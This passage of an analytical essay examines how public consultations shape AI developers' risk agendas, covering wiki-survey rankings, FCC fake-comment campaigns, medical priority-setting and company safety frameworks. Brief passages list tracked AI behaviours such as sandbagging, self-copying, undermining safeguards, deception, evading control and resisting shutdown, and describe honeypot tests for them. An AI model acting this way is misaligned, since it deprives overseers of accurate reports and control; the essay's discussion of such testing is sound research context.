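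In its two-paragraph reply in the published report, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed "more thorough evaluation and clearer articulation", and said it was committed to research and partnerships in line with the recommendations. It didn't mention release criteria or name any new evaluation, date or budget. Most of the reply lists work OpenAI had already begun, such as grants to ten teams experimenting with public input, a network of outside testers, and material to help people understand AI.

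That was enough to meet a promise to consider the ranking and respond to it. But an outsider can learn little from it about how much the ranking influenced OpenAI, because the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's account of that model's risks, had already discussed overreliance.

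## Whether open submissions broaden or distort the agenda

Participants in the 2023 exercise wrote 44 of the 136 statements, including the top five. Citizens Foundation, which supplied the voting platform for the Collective Intelligence Project, concluded that the public "did not simply validate an expert agenda; it expanded it". That may be true, but the top-five ranking can't establish it, because a statement can rank highly for reasons that have little to do with the risk it describes.

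Open submissions, in which participants state concerns in their own words, broaden an agenda if they add risks missing from the organisers' list and other people endorse those risks. A suggestion that nobody else supports is only one person's idea, and a popular rewording of a risk already on the list gives a developer nothing new to test. The same process can also distort the agenda by changing the order of the risks for reasons other than what the public thinks of them, such as who chose to write in, how they worded a statement, or how few votes it received.

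### Ships, fracking and the top ten

People given a closed list rarely point out what is missing from it. Salganik and Levy, who created the All Our Ideas website, describe an older experiment on what people value in a job. When researchers offered five answers, virtually everyone chose one of them, but when they offered none, nearly 60 per cent gave an answer that wasn't among the five.

Salganik and Levy followed two organisations that used wiki surveys to avoid this problem. New York's city government started with 25 ideas for a greener city. Residents sent in 464 more, and the city accepted 244 of them. The OECD, an international organisation of mostly rich countries, asked people around the world for the most important action to take in education. It started with 60 ideas, later withdrew six, and accepted 231 of the 534 that participants submitted.

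| Wiki survey | Statements in the pool | Written by participants | Participants' share of the top places | Expected if origin made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2010–11 | 269 | 244 (91%) | 8 of 10 | 9.1 |
| OECD, 2010 | 285 | 231 (81%) | 7 of 10 | 8.1 |
| With OpenAI, 2023 | 136 | 44 (32%) | 5 of 5 | 1.6 |

Participants wrote most of the top ten ideas in New York and at the OECD, but they also wrote most of the ideas being ranked. In New York, 2 of the city's 25 ideas (8 per cent) reached the top ten, compared with 8 of the residents' 244 (about 3 per cent). That difference is small enough to be chance. These cases give no reason to think that an idea does better because a member of the public wrote it.

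Salganik and Levy explain the top rankings by the number of ideas each group contributed, the ideas' average score, and how widely the scores varied. In both surveys, participants' ideas scored lower on average than the organisers'. But participants contributed far more ideas, and their scores varied more, so they included some of the most popular ideas and some of the least popular.

The officials who ran the surveys found two kinds of value in the popular submissions. One was information they didn't already have. For example, a New Yorker proposed plugging ships into the electricity grid so that they wouldn't run their engines in port. City staff had not listed this idea, perhaps because it fell between those who worked on energy and those who worked on freight. It meets both conditions for broadening because it was new to staff and popular with voters.

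Other submissions put a familiar idea in new words. The top idea in New York was to keep drinking water clean by banning fracking, a method of extracting gas, in the area that supplies the city's water. An official said his office would simply have written "protect the watershed". The OECD's staff enjoyed "Teach to think, not to regurgitate", which they would never have written themselves. The fracking idea was also more specific, because it named a particular danger where the staff would have named a general aim. That kind of rewording would be useful to a developer too, since a specific danger is easier to test for.

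### A 1 in 330 chance

The 2023 result differs from both earlier cases because participants wrote only a third of the pool and still took every top place. If origin made no difference, the chance that a participant wrote the first-placed statement would be 44 in 136. That would leave 43 participants' statements among the remaining 135, and so on down to fifth place:

44/136 × 43/135 × 42/134 × 41/133 × 40/132 ≈ 0.003, or 0.3 per cent

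The probability that participants' statements would take all five places by chance is about 0.3 per cent, or 1 in 330. By the same method, the organisers' 92 seed statements had about a 14 per cent chance of taking all five, so that result would not have been surprising. The 0.3 per cent figure is probably a little too low, because similar statements tend to rise together. For example, if many participants submitted calls for careful oversight, a general liking for oversight would have raised all of them. But even a chance several times larger would be small, so something about the participants' statements probably helped them.

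Participants may have had better ideas. The moderators removed duplicates, so they presumably thought that each accepted submission added something to the seeds. But two of the five winners, the call for sufficient regulation and the wish that AI should help people and not hurt them, name no particular risk. A third mentions "subversive purposes" without explaining them. A fourth, about hate speech, planned violence and harmful questions, names familiar risks. Only the statement about overreliance might identify a neglected risk, and OpenAI had already discussed overreliance in its account of GPT-4.

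Plainer language might have helped the public's statements, since ordinary people may write more naturally than researchers. However, the organisers had tried to write the seeds in accessible language, and some of the winners are hard to read. For example, the statement in second place is a request that "sufficient regulations are installed as to make this source is a positive for society". Voters presumably liked the general idea despite the grammar.

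Broad wording, which also favoured the governance statements, is a better explanation. A statement that combines several concerns can win a vote if any one of them appeals to the voter. If each of three concerns alone would persuade 30 per cent of voters to choose a statement over a typical rival, and the concerns appeal to people independently, about 66 per cent (1 − 0.7³) would choose a statement that combined all three. The third-placed statement lists at least four things that AI should detect, check or refuse, and the winner combines public understanding with overreliance.

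A wider spread of scores could also have put participants' statements at the top, as it did in New York. Suppose the 92 seeds and the 44 submissions both average 50, but the seeds have a standard deviation of 6 points and the submissions have one of 10. If the scores follow a bell curve, about four submissions and one seed would score above 63, and the same numbers would score below 37. Submissions would hold most of the places at both ends of the ranking, even though they were no better on average.

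The bottom of the 2023 ranking partly fits this explanation. The Collective Intelligence Project's report shows who wrote the top five statements but not the bottom five. Participants appear to have written at least the two lowest, which don't complete the sentence the organisers had set. The statements about flattery and about attachment to chatbots read more like seed statements. If participants wrote three of the bottom five, that would be more than the 1.6 expected by chance, but not remarkably so.

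Scores also spread out when statements receive few votes. If all 44 submissions had a true score of exactly 50 but received only 30 votes each, about two would score above 63 by chance and about two below 37. With the 274 votes per statement estimated earlier for the exercise, almost none would score that far from 50.

The site's catch-up rule, which favours pairs with few votes, is a partial remedy. In Salganik and Levy's version, a pair's chance of appearing is proportional to 1 ÷ (votes so far + 1), up to a limit, so a pair with no votes is up to ten times as likely to appear as a pair with nine. If the 2023 version of the site used the same rule, a statement submitted on the second day would soon have had as many votes as the seeds, but one submitted on the last afternoon would not. The organisers could settle the question by publishing each statement's vote count and submission date.

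Broad wording seems the most likely main reason the participants' statements won, because it is visible in those statements, though a wider spread may also have helped. The organisers could test this cheaply by rewriting the top five statements and a few good seed statements so that each names one concern at the same level of detail, then asking a new sample to vote. If the participants' statements still won, their ideas would be the better explanation.

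It also matters who writes the submissions. At most 44 of the 1,000 participants wrote the accepted ones, and at most five wrote the top five. In New York, a limit of one idea per person would have excluded nearly half of what residents sent in, so a few enthusiasts wrote much of the list. Even if a representative sample votes on such a list, the people who write it are still the ones who like making suggestions.

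### Asking without a list

Surveys answered entirely in people's own words can show whether overreliance won in 2023 only because of its wording. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, published in September 2025, found that 57 per cent of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high or very high. Pew asked these people for their main reason.

The most common reason, given by 27 per cent of them, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy or less able to think critically. Another 18 per cent mentioned AI's effect on the accuracy of information, 17 per cent doubted that people could control AI, and 11 per cent mentioned crime and other malicious uses. One teacher wrote that children need to develop curiosity and problem-solving for themselves, and that AI was slowly taking these traits away.

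No researcher had suggested the answer, and people weren't voting on a clever combination of concerns, so it is harder to dismiss the 2023 winner as a product of its wording. Cognitive dependency also came second on Anthropic's closed list, which means three different methods put something like overreliance near the top. Specialists already knew about this risk, so the open answers seem to have revealed only that people gave it a high priority, which is still useful to a developer.

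The share of people who report concern about lost abilities depends heavily on the question format. Pew asked for one main reason, and 27 per cent of those who saw high risks gave this one, which is about 15 per cent of all adults (0.57 × 0.27). Anthropic let people flag as many harms as they liked, and its figure was 56 per cent. Job loss came first in Anthropic's survey but isn't among the four reasons that Pew singles out. People may think of unemployment as a threat to themselves and of lost abilities as a threat to society, and Pew asked about society.

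Open questions let respondents go beyond a preset list, but researchers still have to group the answers afterwards. Pew's analysts counted weaker thinking and weaker relationships as one reason, at 27 per cent. If they had separated the two, and the 27 per cent had split fairly evenly, accurate information would have come first with 18 per cent. The ranking of AI researchers' written worries was just as sensitive to grouping.

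An open question can also miss risks. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Britain to write down three things most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It compared their answers with a 2023 YouGov poll that let people choose up to three causes from a list.

| Possible cause of extinction | Wrote it down, 2024 | Chose it from a list, 2023 |
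|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

The two methods ranked these five causes in almost the same order. Only the top two changed places, which gives a Spearman's rank correlation of 1 − 6 × 2 ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.9. But AI's share was about half as large when people had to think of causes themselves, while the shares for climate change, pandemics and asteroids all rose.

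The decline for AI is even larger after adjusting for the number of answers each person gave. Nearly everyone in the 2024 survey wrote down three causes, while the YouGov totals suggest that most people in that poll picked about two. AI therefore made up roughly 3 per cent of the causes written down (9 ÷ 300) and 8.5 per cent of those picked (17 ÷ 200). The two polls used different samples in different years, so the difference in format may not explain the whole gap.

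Rethink Priorities offers two possible reasons why people might choose AI from a list of extinction causes but not name it unprompted. They may not think of AI until someone mentions it, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but worry that it looks silly to write down, until they see it on a list and feel reassured. In either case, respondents who don't name a risk haven't rejected it. A developer that used only open submissions could therefore miss dangers that people would take seriously if somebody raised them, especially unfamiliar ones such as engineered pathogens.

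### When anyone can write in

The people in these surveys answered because a researcher had recruited them. Government consultations usually accept comments from anyone, and campaigns can exploit this.

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging more for faster access. It received more than 22 million. An investigation by New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021). A campaign funded by the broadband industry had submitted millions of fake comments in favour of repeal.

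The other side's numbers were inflated as well. According to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*, the broadband campaign accounted for roughly 8.5 million comments, and a college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million. Only a little over 4 million comments were genuine, so the student's total was nearly twice that of all the real commenters. A count of the comments would mainly have reflected these two operations rather than what Americans thought.

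American agencies must consider public comments when they write regulations, which is why Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) describes fake comments as a threat to the integrity of the process. The investigation that exposed them, described in the New York Office of the Attorney General's *Fake Comments*, drew on tens of thousands of internal emails, as well as bank records, invoices and hundreds of millions of data records. An AI company that invited the public to rank its risks would have no power to demand such evidence. Language models have also made it easy to write a million comments that all differ, so a search for identical text would catch fewer fakes.

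The consultation on the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan was much smaller. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 responses after the comment period closed on 15 March 2025. The White House's *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House’s AI Action Plan* (2025) says the volume "reflects the deep interest Americans have in the future of AI". But, as with any open consultation, the volume doesn't show how many other Americans shared the commenters' priorities.

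IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found that the vast majority of the roughly 10,000 comments came from individuals. About 755, or 7.5 per cent, came from companies, nonprofits, local governments, professional associations and similar bodies. Whether these organisations had influence beyond their share of the comments depends on how officials read them, and officials with that many comments have to choose which to read closely.

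Selecting submissions by length, a common practice, gives organisations an advantage. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that people submit to American agencies about AI, collected 13,698 comments from several consultations. It excluded attachments shorter than two pages because earlier work had found that short ones rarely contained anything substantive. This removed 10,452 comments, or 76 per cent, about four fifths of which individuals had written. Some of the excluded comments were about a paragraph long, with a median of 113 words.

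This length filter suits researchers looking for citations and data, but someone looking for neglected risks would miss a lot by using it. A nurse can describe how a chatbot misled a patient in far fewer than 113 words, and the winning statement of 2023 had 21. If the organisers of an open consultation on AI risks count comments, campaigns can dominate, but if they read only the long ones, they mostly hear from people who are paid to write them.

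### Patients and breathing exercises

Medicine has a better model of open submission. The James Lind Alliance, a British initiative, helps patients, carers and clinicians agree on which questions about treatments most need research. Each of its partnerships covers one condition, such as asthma or stroke. Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015) describe the process in *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research*.

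A partnership begins with an open question, such as "What questions about X would you like to see answered by research?" An information specialist combines similar replies, with help from patients and clinicians. The partnership then checks each question against systematic reviews, which gather all the reliable research on a topic, and removes any question that an up-to-date review has already answered. The remaining questions go to an open vote that lasts one or two months. Organisers record voters' age, gender and similar details to see which groups took part.

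The vote produces a shortlist of up to 30 questions for a workshop, where small groups of patients, carers and clinicians discuss and rank them in as many as three rounds. The organisers change who is in each group at least once and add up the rankings after each round. Neutral facilitators try to give everyone a fair share of the time, and the whole workshop then agrees on a top ten.

Crowe and colleagues compared the priorities of the first 14 partnerships with random samples of clinical trials that had recruited patients in Britain over roughly the same years. The table shows the types of treatment mentioned in each group, using figures that Crowe and colleagues corrected later in 2015.

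| Type of treatment | Patients' and clinicians' priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and biological medicines | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnosis | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| Education, psychological and physical therapy, exercise, diet, social care and other | 59% | 32% | 3% |

Companies' interest in testing the drugs they sell can't be the only reason for the gap, because non-commercial trials also mentioned drugs twice as often as the partnerships did. Crowe and colleagues suggest that drug trials are easier to design and interpret than trials of therapy or social care, and that some questions never occur to researchers. The asthma partnership found strong support for research on breathing exercises. The chair of a British respiratory research group said this priority would never have been identified without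 the partnership, and a funder then paid for a trial.

Breathing exercises satisfy both conditions for broadening, and this submission also changed what researchers did. The overall gap between 18 and 86 per cent is weaker evidence. The last row includes questions that named no particular treatment, such as which treatments could reduce weight gain in schizophrenia, and the answer could be a drug. Crowe and colleagues also acknowledge that a trial registry may miss other kinds of research and that trials already under way could not have followed priorities set at the same time. Crowe's co-author Iain Chalmers worked at the related James Lind Initiative, so the study wasn't an independent audit.

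A separate review reached a similar conclusion about kidney disease. *Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent* reports that only about 20 per cent of clinical research addressed the ten main priorities of patients on or nearing dialysis and their caregivers. Four of the ten received virtually no attention, which is more worrying than the overall share. Twenty per cent isn't obviously too little, since kidney researchers have many other questions to answer.

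The partnerships also differ from a public ranking because they bring together people who live with a condition and people who treat it, rather than a representative sample. The top tens don't show that laypeople disagree with doctors, because clinicians helped to choose them. The disagreement is between the people who use research and the people who fund and conduct it. The method has nevertheless lasted, and by 2024 the alliance had produced enough top tens for Crocker, Moore and colleagues to synthesise them in *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom* (2024).

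### Anyone may suggest, a sample decides

The FCC's count was easy to corrupt because anyone could both raise a point and add to its apparent support as often as they liked. An AI developer can avoid this by inviting anyone, including fraud victims, carers and campaigners, to suggest risks, and then asking a representative sample to vote on the resulting list. Under this system, the student's 7.7 million comments would have been a single entry for voters to accept or reject.

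Choosing voters by random sample is the most important safeguard, because it works even when the organisers can't tell which submissions are genuine. A campaign could still add its concern to the list, but it couldn't choose the voters. Salganik and Levy, whose two case studies didn't use random samples, recommend combining wiki surveys with representative panels. The organisers of the 2023 exercise tried to do this, but it is unclear whether some ChatGPT users' votes also counted.

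Organisers still need to remove duplicate statements from the list before the vote. Suppose a statement about scams wins 60 per cent of its contests against 135 rivals, but would win only 35 per cent against one very popular statement. If a campaign adds 20 reworded copies of the popular statement, the score for scams falls to (135 × 60 + 20 × 35) ÷ 155 ≈ 57, even though no voter has changed their mind. This three-point drop is most of the four-point gap between first and fifth place in 2023.

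Removing duplicates requires judgement, because two similar sentences may describe different risks. The 2023 moderators kept separate statements about misinformation and disinformation, which ranked 27 places apart. The James Lind Alliance involves patients and clinicians when it combines questions, and a developer could ask some contributors to check that a merged statement still expresses what they meant.

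*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a legal paper on how agencies could use AI, proposes grouping comments by the issue they raise. Agencies would count form letters as a sign of how much the public cares about an issue, without treating each one as independent evidence, and would disclose the weights they used. Grouping would help people find rare comments among thousands. But the number of form letters depends on how well a campaign is organised, so a representative vote is a better measure of public concern.

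Every statement also needs a similar number of votes. The catch-up rule helps, and organisers can do more by closing submissions before the final vote and giving each voter the same number of contests. A shortlist, like the alliance's, makes the scores much more precise because each statement appears in more contests. If 1,000 people each vote on 20 pairs, each statement appears about 294 times on average in a list of 136, but about 1,333 times in a shortlist of 30. The margin of error for the difference between scores of 67 and 63 then falls from about 8 points to 3.6, just below the 4-point gap. A new sample of people should vote on the shortlist, because some statements will have reached it partly by luck.

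There is less direct evidence for balanced wording, since nobody has rerun the 2023 vote with matched statements. At a minimum, organisers can limit each statement to one concern and rank rules such as "sufficient regulation" separately from risks such as scams. They can also write a narrow and a broad version of a concern and show each to a random half of the voters. If "people keep the ability to think for themselves" finishes far below "people understand what AI is and don't rely on it too much", the developer can tell from the gap how much the wording contributed.

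Moderators have more power over the result than people might expect. New York rejected 47 per cent of residents' ideas as inappropriate or duplicates, and the OECD rejected 57 per cent of its submissions on the same grounds. The 2023 moderators also rewrote some confusing statements. When the organiser is a company or works with one, people may suspect that moderators rejected submissions because they would embarrass the company. Setting the rules in advance doesn't remove that suspicion, but publishing each rejected or rewritten submission with the reason would let outsiders check.

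Voting platforms need protection against manipulation. In one early wiki survey, a participant kept clicking "I can't decide" until a favourite idea appeared, and then voted for it. Salganik and Levy responded by discarding any vote cast straight after "I can't decide". But their site had no login, so one person could vote as several people by changing browsers. Recruiting a sample and giving each member one personal link would make that much harder.

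An AI developer would need to change the alliance's evidence check before using it. The partnerships drop questions that research has already answered, but a developer shouldn't drop a risk just because it already has a test or safeguard for it, since people may want that work to continue. Instead, it could publish a note on its current work beside each risk. Specialists should also be able to add risks to the list, because the British survey suggests that many people who would choose AI from a list don't think of it unprompted. If the organisers don't reveal who wrote each statement, voters can judge a virologist's suggestion and a bus driver's on the same terms.

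## What AI developers test, and what public input has changed

A public ranking can improve safety only if a risk that ranks high in it can get onto the list of things a company tests. The surveys of experts leave out nearly all the people who write those lists, so the best evidence of a developer's agenda comes from the safety framework it publishes and the system cards that report its tests of each new model.

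### What the three frameworks track

OpenAI closely tracks three kinds of capability under the second version of its Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a system speeding up AI research, including work on itself. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards during development as well as before release, and OpenAI promised to halt development until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate.

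OpenAI was still using this framework in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. By then it was also rewriting its safety rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company's new monitoring requires about 20 per cent more computing. The posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026 on OpenAI's *Safety* news page don't include a new version of the framework, so the 2025 version appears to remain in force.

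Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers "severe risks" from the most powerful capabilities of its models. The company sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model might pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless staff add protections. An outside summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, divides the risks into misuse, which covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and a second group that covers machine-learning research and misalignment. In April 2026 the company also introduced Tracked Capability Levels in some of these areas, according to a note added to an earlier post (Google DeepMind, 2025). In that post, the company says it addresses risks in proportion to their severity.

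Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls a voluntary framework for "catastrophic risks" (Anthropic, 2026). Earlier versions set thresholds for CBRN weapons and for AI that automates AI research, and tied a set of protections to each. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, is organised differently. It has chapters on a Frontier Safety Roadmap and on Risk Reports, with rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access (Anthropic, 2026).

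The three companies are typical in starting from the worst outcomes. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One common element is a set of thresholds at which a capability would pose severe risk and require new protections.

### Why job loss doesn't qualify

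A company that looks only for severe or catastrophic harm will probably leave out the public's top two fears. For OpenAI, severity is one of five criteria that a risk must meet. The risk must also be plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

Job loss might count as a severe harm under OpenAI's definition. OpenAI considers a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Suppose AI put two million people out of work for two years each, and they would otherwise have earned $60,000 a year. They would lose 2,000,000 × 2 × $60,000 = $240 billion, which would meet the economic threshold if lost wages count as damage.

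Unemployment does worse on measurement, because OpenAI wants tests of a model's capabilities that closely track the potential for harm. Staff can test whether a model does a bookkeeper's tasks well, but whether her employer then dismisses her depends on wages, contracts and what customers will accept. The last criterion is even harder to meet. Unemployment builds up over years, and governments can respond with retraining or benefits, so the harm is neither immediate nor clearly beyond remedy.

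Dependency on chatbots fails at an earlier criterion. A student who can't write a page without a chatbot is not gravely injured in the ordinary sense, and there is no agreed monetary value for what she has lost. Researchers would have to follow people for months to detect the loss, whereas a capability test examines only the model. An advocate could argue that the harm is irremediable if a whole generation never learns to write, but nobody could prove this until it was too late for the criterion to serve as a warning.

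OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the most severe risks get attention "commensurate with their magnitude", and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. This is a reasonable defence for job loss, most of which a single developer probably can't prevent. It is weaker for dependency, which OpenAI's criteria exclude even though the company may have a good deal of control over it, since it decides whether its chatbot writes a student's essay or helps her write it. The fifth criterion covers whether anyone can repair a harm afterwards, not how much of it the company could prevent.

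The severity bar also contains a value judgement. If we take "thousands" as 2,000 deaths and "hundreds of billions" as $200 billion, the bar treats $100 million of damage as equivalent to one death. The MIT panel's severity scale implied $100,000. In a separate document written for legal purposes, OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident, which implies $20 million. None of these figures was meant as an exchange rate, and the first depends on how one reads two vague phrases. But for a given number of deaths, a higher dollar threshold makes it harder for a purely economic harm to qualify. Biology doesn't settle where to set that threshold, and a representative sample of the public could reasonably be asked.

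The framework does have a place for dangers that nobody can yet measure well. OpenAI calls them Research Categories, and there are five:

- working for long periods without human direction
- deliberately underperforming on tests, known as sandbagging
- surviving and copying itself without help
- undermining safeguards
- helping to create nuclear or radiological threats

For each of them, staff commit to developing a threat model, improving measurement methods and publishing summaries of their findings where feasible. So a risk isn't kept off the company's list just because it is hard to measure. Dependency would still have to show some potential for severe harm, and whether it does is again a question of what counts as severe.

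### Persuasion goes out, manipulation comes in

Developers can change the list quickly. The first version of OpenAI's framework included persuasion as a category, but the company removed it in April 2025. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported the change.

OpenAI's two reasons were that risks from persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It said it would deal with them by other means. Its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. Its staff investigate influence operations. The company also supports C2PA, a standard for recording where a picture or video came from, and state laws on the same subject.

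These measures may work, but after April 2025 no level of persuasive ability could hold up a release under the framework, whereas High capability in biology can. The company made this change even though both the public and experts rank misinformation, the closest item to persuasion in most surveys, near the top. The two aren't the same, since a true message can also manipulate people. Still, it would be hard to explain the change as deference to outside experts.

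Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction by adding harmful manipulation to its framework. The term refers to the misuse of a model to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

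Two companies with similar knowledge thus made opposite decisions about nearly the same risk within half a year. Neither decision can follow directly from the evidence, and the companies probably disagree about which harms are severe and who is responsible for preventing them.

In May 2026 OpenAI brought manipulation back into its documents, in the Frontier Governance Framework it wrote for Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) explains that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to assess risks including harmful manipulation. The code was published in July 2025 and may also have influenced Google's decision two months later, though the timing alone isn't enough to show that.

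The law therefore made OpenAI list a risk that the company had removed from its own list. This supports the argument that citizens should influence AI companies through their legislatures. But a legal requirement may not ensure that a company assesses a risk as thoroughly as it assesses others. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not yet for manipulation. It also describes three tiers of capability, with examples, for cyberattacks and weapons, but none for manipulation.

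OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is a better way to address manipulation than testing before it. This is partly right, because no laboratory test can predict whether a government will use a model to run 10,000 false accounts. But a test can measure how far a model shifts people's opinions in conversation, which is useful to know before millions of people talk to it. Monitoring starts only when the model is in use, and it misses campaigns in which someone copies text from OpenAI's service and posts it elsewhere, unless staff can link the two.

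### Tests outside the frameworks

System cards cover more than the frameworks do. In October 2025 OpenAI updated the default model in ChatGPT and published an addendum to the GPT-5 system card. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced one set of tests for answers that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it, and another for how the model responds when a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. A language model grades each answer, and the main score is the share that doesn't break OpenAI's rules. In a companion post, OpenAI said it would add both subjects to its standard testing of future models.

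OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates don't show how often things go wrong in ordinary use. The tests are good for comparing one version of a model with the next but nearly useless for estimating how much harm occurs. OpenAI also grades only single answers, so the tests could fail to detect a person becoming dependent over a year of conversations in which every answer was acceptable.

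Public priorities probably did not prompt this change. Participants in the 2023 exercise had put attachment to chatbots near the bottom of their list, and the new tests came two months after newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. OpenAI had agreed in 2023 that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation, but the new tests covered emotional overreliance. They do not measure whether people stop thinking for themselves, which is what the roundtable participants had described.

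Other companies test outside their frameworks too. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reported on child safety, political and social bias, and sycophancy. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that the model had met the company's launch thresholds for child safety. Google's thresholds show that a developer can make a release depend on an everyday harm without treating it as a catastrophe.

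The table lists the public's leading concerns alongside these tests. Ranks out of 20 come from Anthropic's survey, and ranks out of six come from Annenberg's.

| Public concern | Place | What developers test or track | By what means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 1st of 20 | No tracked capability at OpenAI or Google DeepMind | OpenAI publishes economic research |
| Cognitive dependency | 2nd of 20 | Emotional reliance, a related harm (OpenAI) | Difficult conversations that a language model grades |
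| Misinformation | 3rd of 20 | Harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind) | Studies with human participants |
| Privacy | 1st of 6 | Answers that reveal personal data (OpenAI) | Checks for forbidden answers |
| Children's safety | 2nd of 6 | Harmful content involving children (all three) | Checks for forbidden answers, launch thresholds at Google |
| Criminal use and terrorism | Below the top three of 20 | Weapons and hacking (all three) | Expert-written tests, outside testers, thresholds that can delay a release |
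| AI going rogue | 20th of 20 | Self-improvement, deception and evasion of control (OpenAI) | Thresholds, staged temptations, reading the model's reasoning |

The strictest tests are in the bottom two rows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) illustrates how much work the last row involves. Staff used a "honeypot", a situation that gives the model an apparent chance to misbehave, and looked for cases where the model reasoned about how someone would grade it. Six days after publication, they added a warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

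The public ranking does not show that OpenAI has its priorities in the wrong order. Respondents ranked rogue AI last mainly because they doubted it would happen, and the developer is better placed than anyone else to prevent it. Job loss ranks first and has no entry beside it in the table, but a capability test would do little for a bookkeeper about to lose her job.

The gaps in the next three rows are harder to excuse. The privacy checks examine what a model reveals, but many people may be more worried about what the company collects. One company has a capability level for manipulation, while another has no tiers for it. Dependency is second on the public's list and largely within a developer's control, but only one form of it has a test. If a public ranking were to change one item on the expert agenda, dependency would be the best candidate.

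### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Developers have asked the public for advice several times since 2023, and some of the advice has had an effect, mostly on how models behave. The most ambitious attempt was Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), run with the Collective Intelligence Project. Anthropic trains its models partly with a constitution, a list of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. Anthropic's staff had written the original constitution.

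Researchers invited about 1,000 Americans, chosen to be representative, to help draft a constitution for an AI model. They used Polis, a website where people submit statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each one. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept statements with broad support across groups with different opinions and turned them into principles. Roughly half of the ideas matched those in Anthropic's own constitution. The public's principles put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

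The researchers then trained two small models with different constitutions. They scored about equally on tests of mathematics and language, but the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a standard test covering nine social characteristics, such as age and disability. This exercise went further than the ranking OpenAI received in the same year, because the researchers acted on the participants' wishes and measured the result.

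But they carried them out in a research model. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added one principle from the exercise to Claude's actual constitution, encouraging respect for disability rights. Anyone can trace this change from a public vote to a product that millions of people used, but it was only one principle, and Anthropic chose it.

### OpenAI asks about behaviour

In 2023, OpenAI's programme on democratic inputs to AI gave ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, $100,000 each to design ways for the public to help decide what rules AI systems should follow. In January 2024 the company reported, among other lessons, that it was difficult to reach people with little internet access and to find agreement in polarised groups. It also announced a new team, called Collective Alignment, to continue the work.

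By February 2025, OpenAI was running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. In August, it published a comparison of its Model Spec with the views of more than 1,000 people around the world on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that participants largely agreed with the Spec and that the company adopted changes where they didn't.

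According to Longterm Wiki's *Collective alignment*, researchers turned the disagreements into proposals, and OpenAI accepted some, deferred others and set the rest aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It also released the data for other researchers to use, which allowed outsiders to check whether the proposals reflected what people had said. This is level L1 on the scale that Ovadya and colleagues proposed, because the company kept control of every decision.

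"Largely agree" should be read with some care, because the level of agreement depends on which cases participants see. Suppose they agree with the Spec 95 per cent of the time on uncontroversial cases and 40 per cent of the time on contested ones. If a fifth of the cases are contested, overall agreement is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 40 = 84 per cent. If half are contested, overall agreement falls to about 68 per cent. Sample size also matters. A worldwide sample of 1,000 spread evenly over 20 countries would include only 50 people from each, with a margin of error of about 14 points, too wide to show whether Kenyans and Koreans want different things.

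Changes to the Spec can also be temporary. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, and had added some sections and retired others. Readers have to compare the two versions line by line to find out whether the changes made in 2025 in response to public input survived. A company that takes public input seriously could make this unnecessary by keeping a public record of each adopted proposal and what later happened to it.

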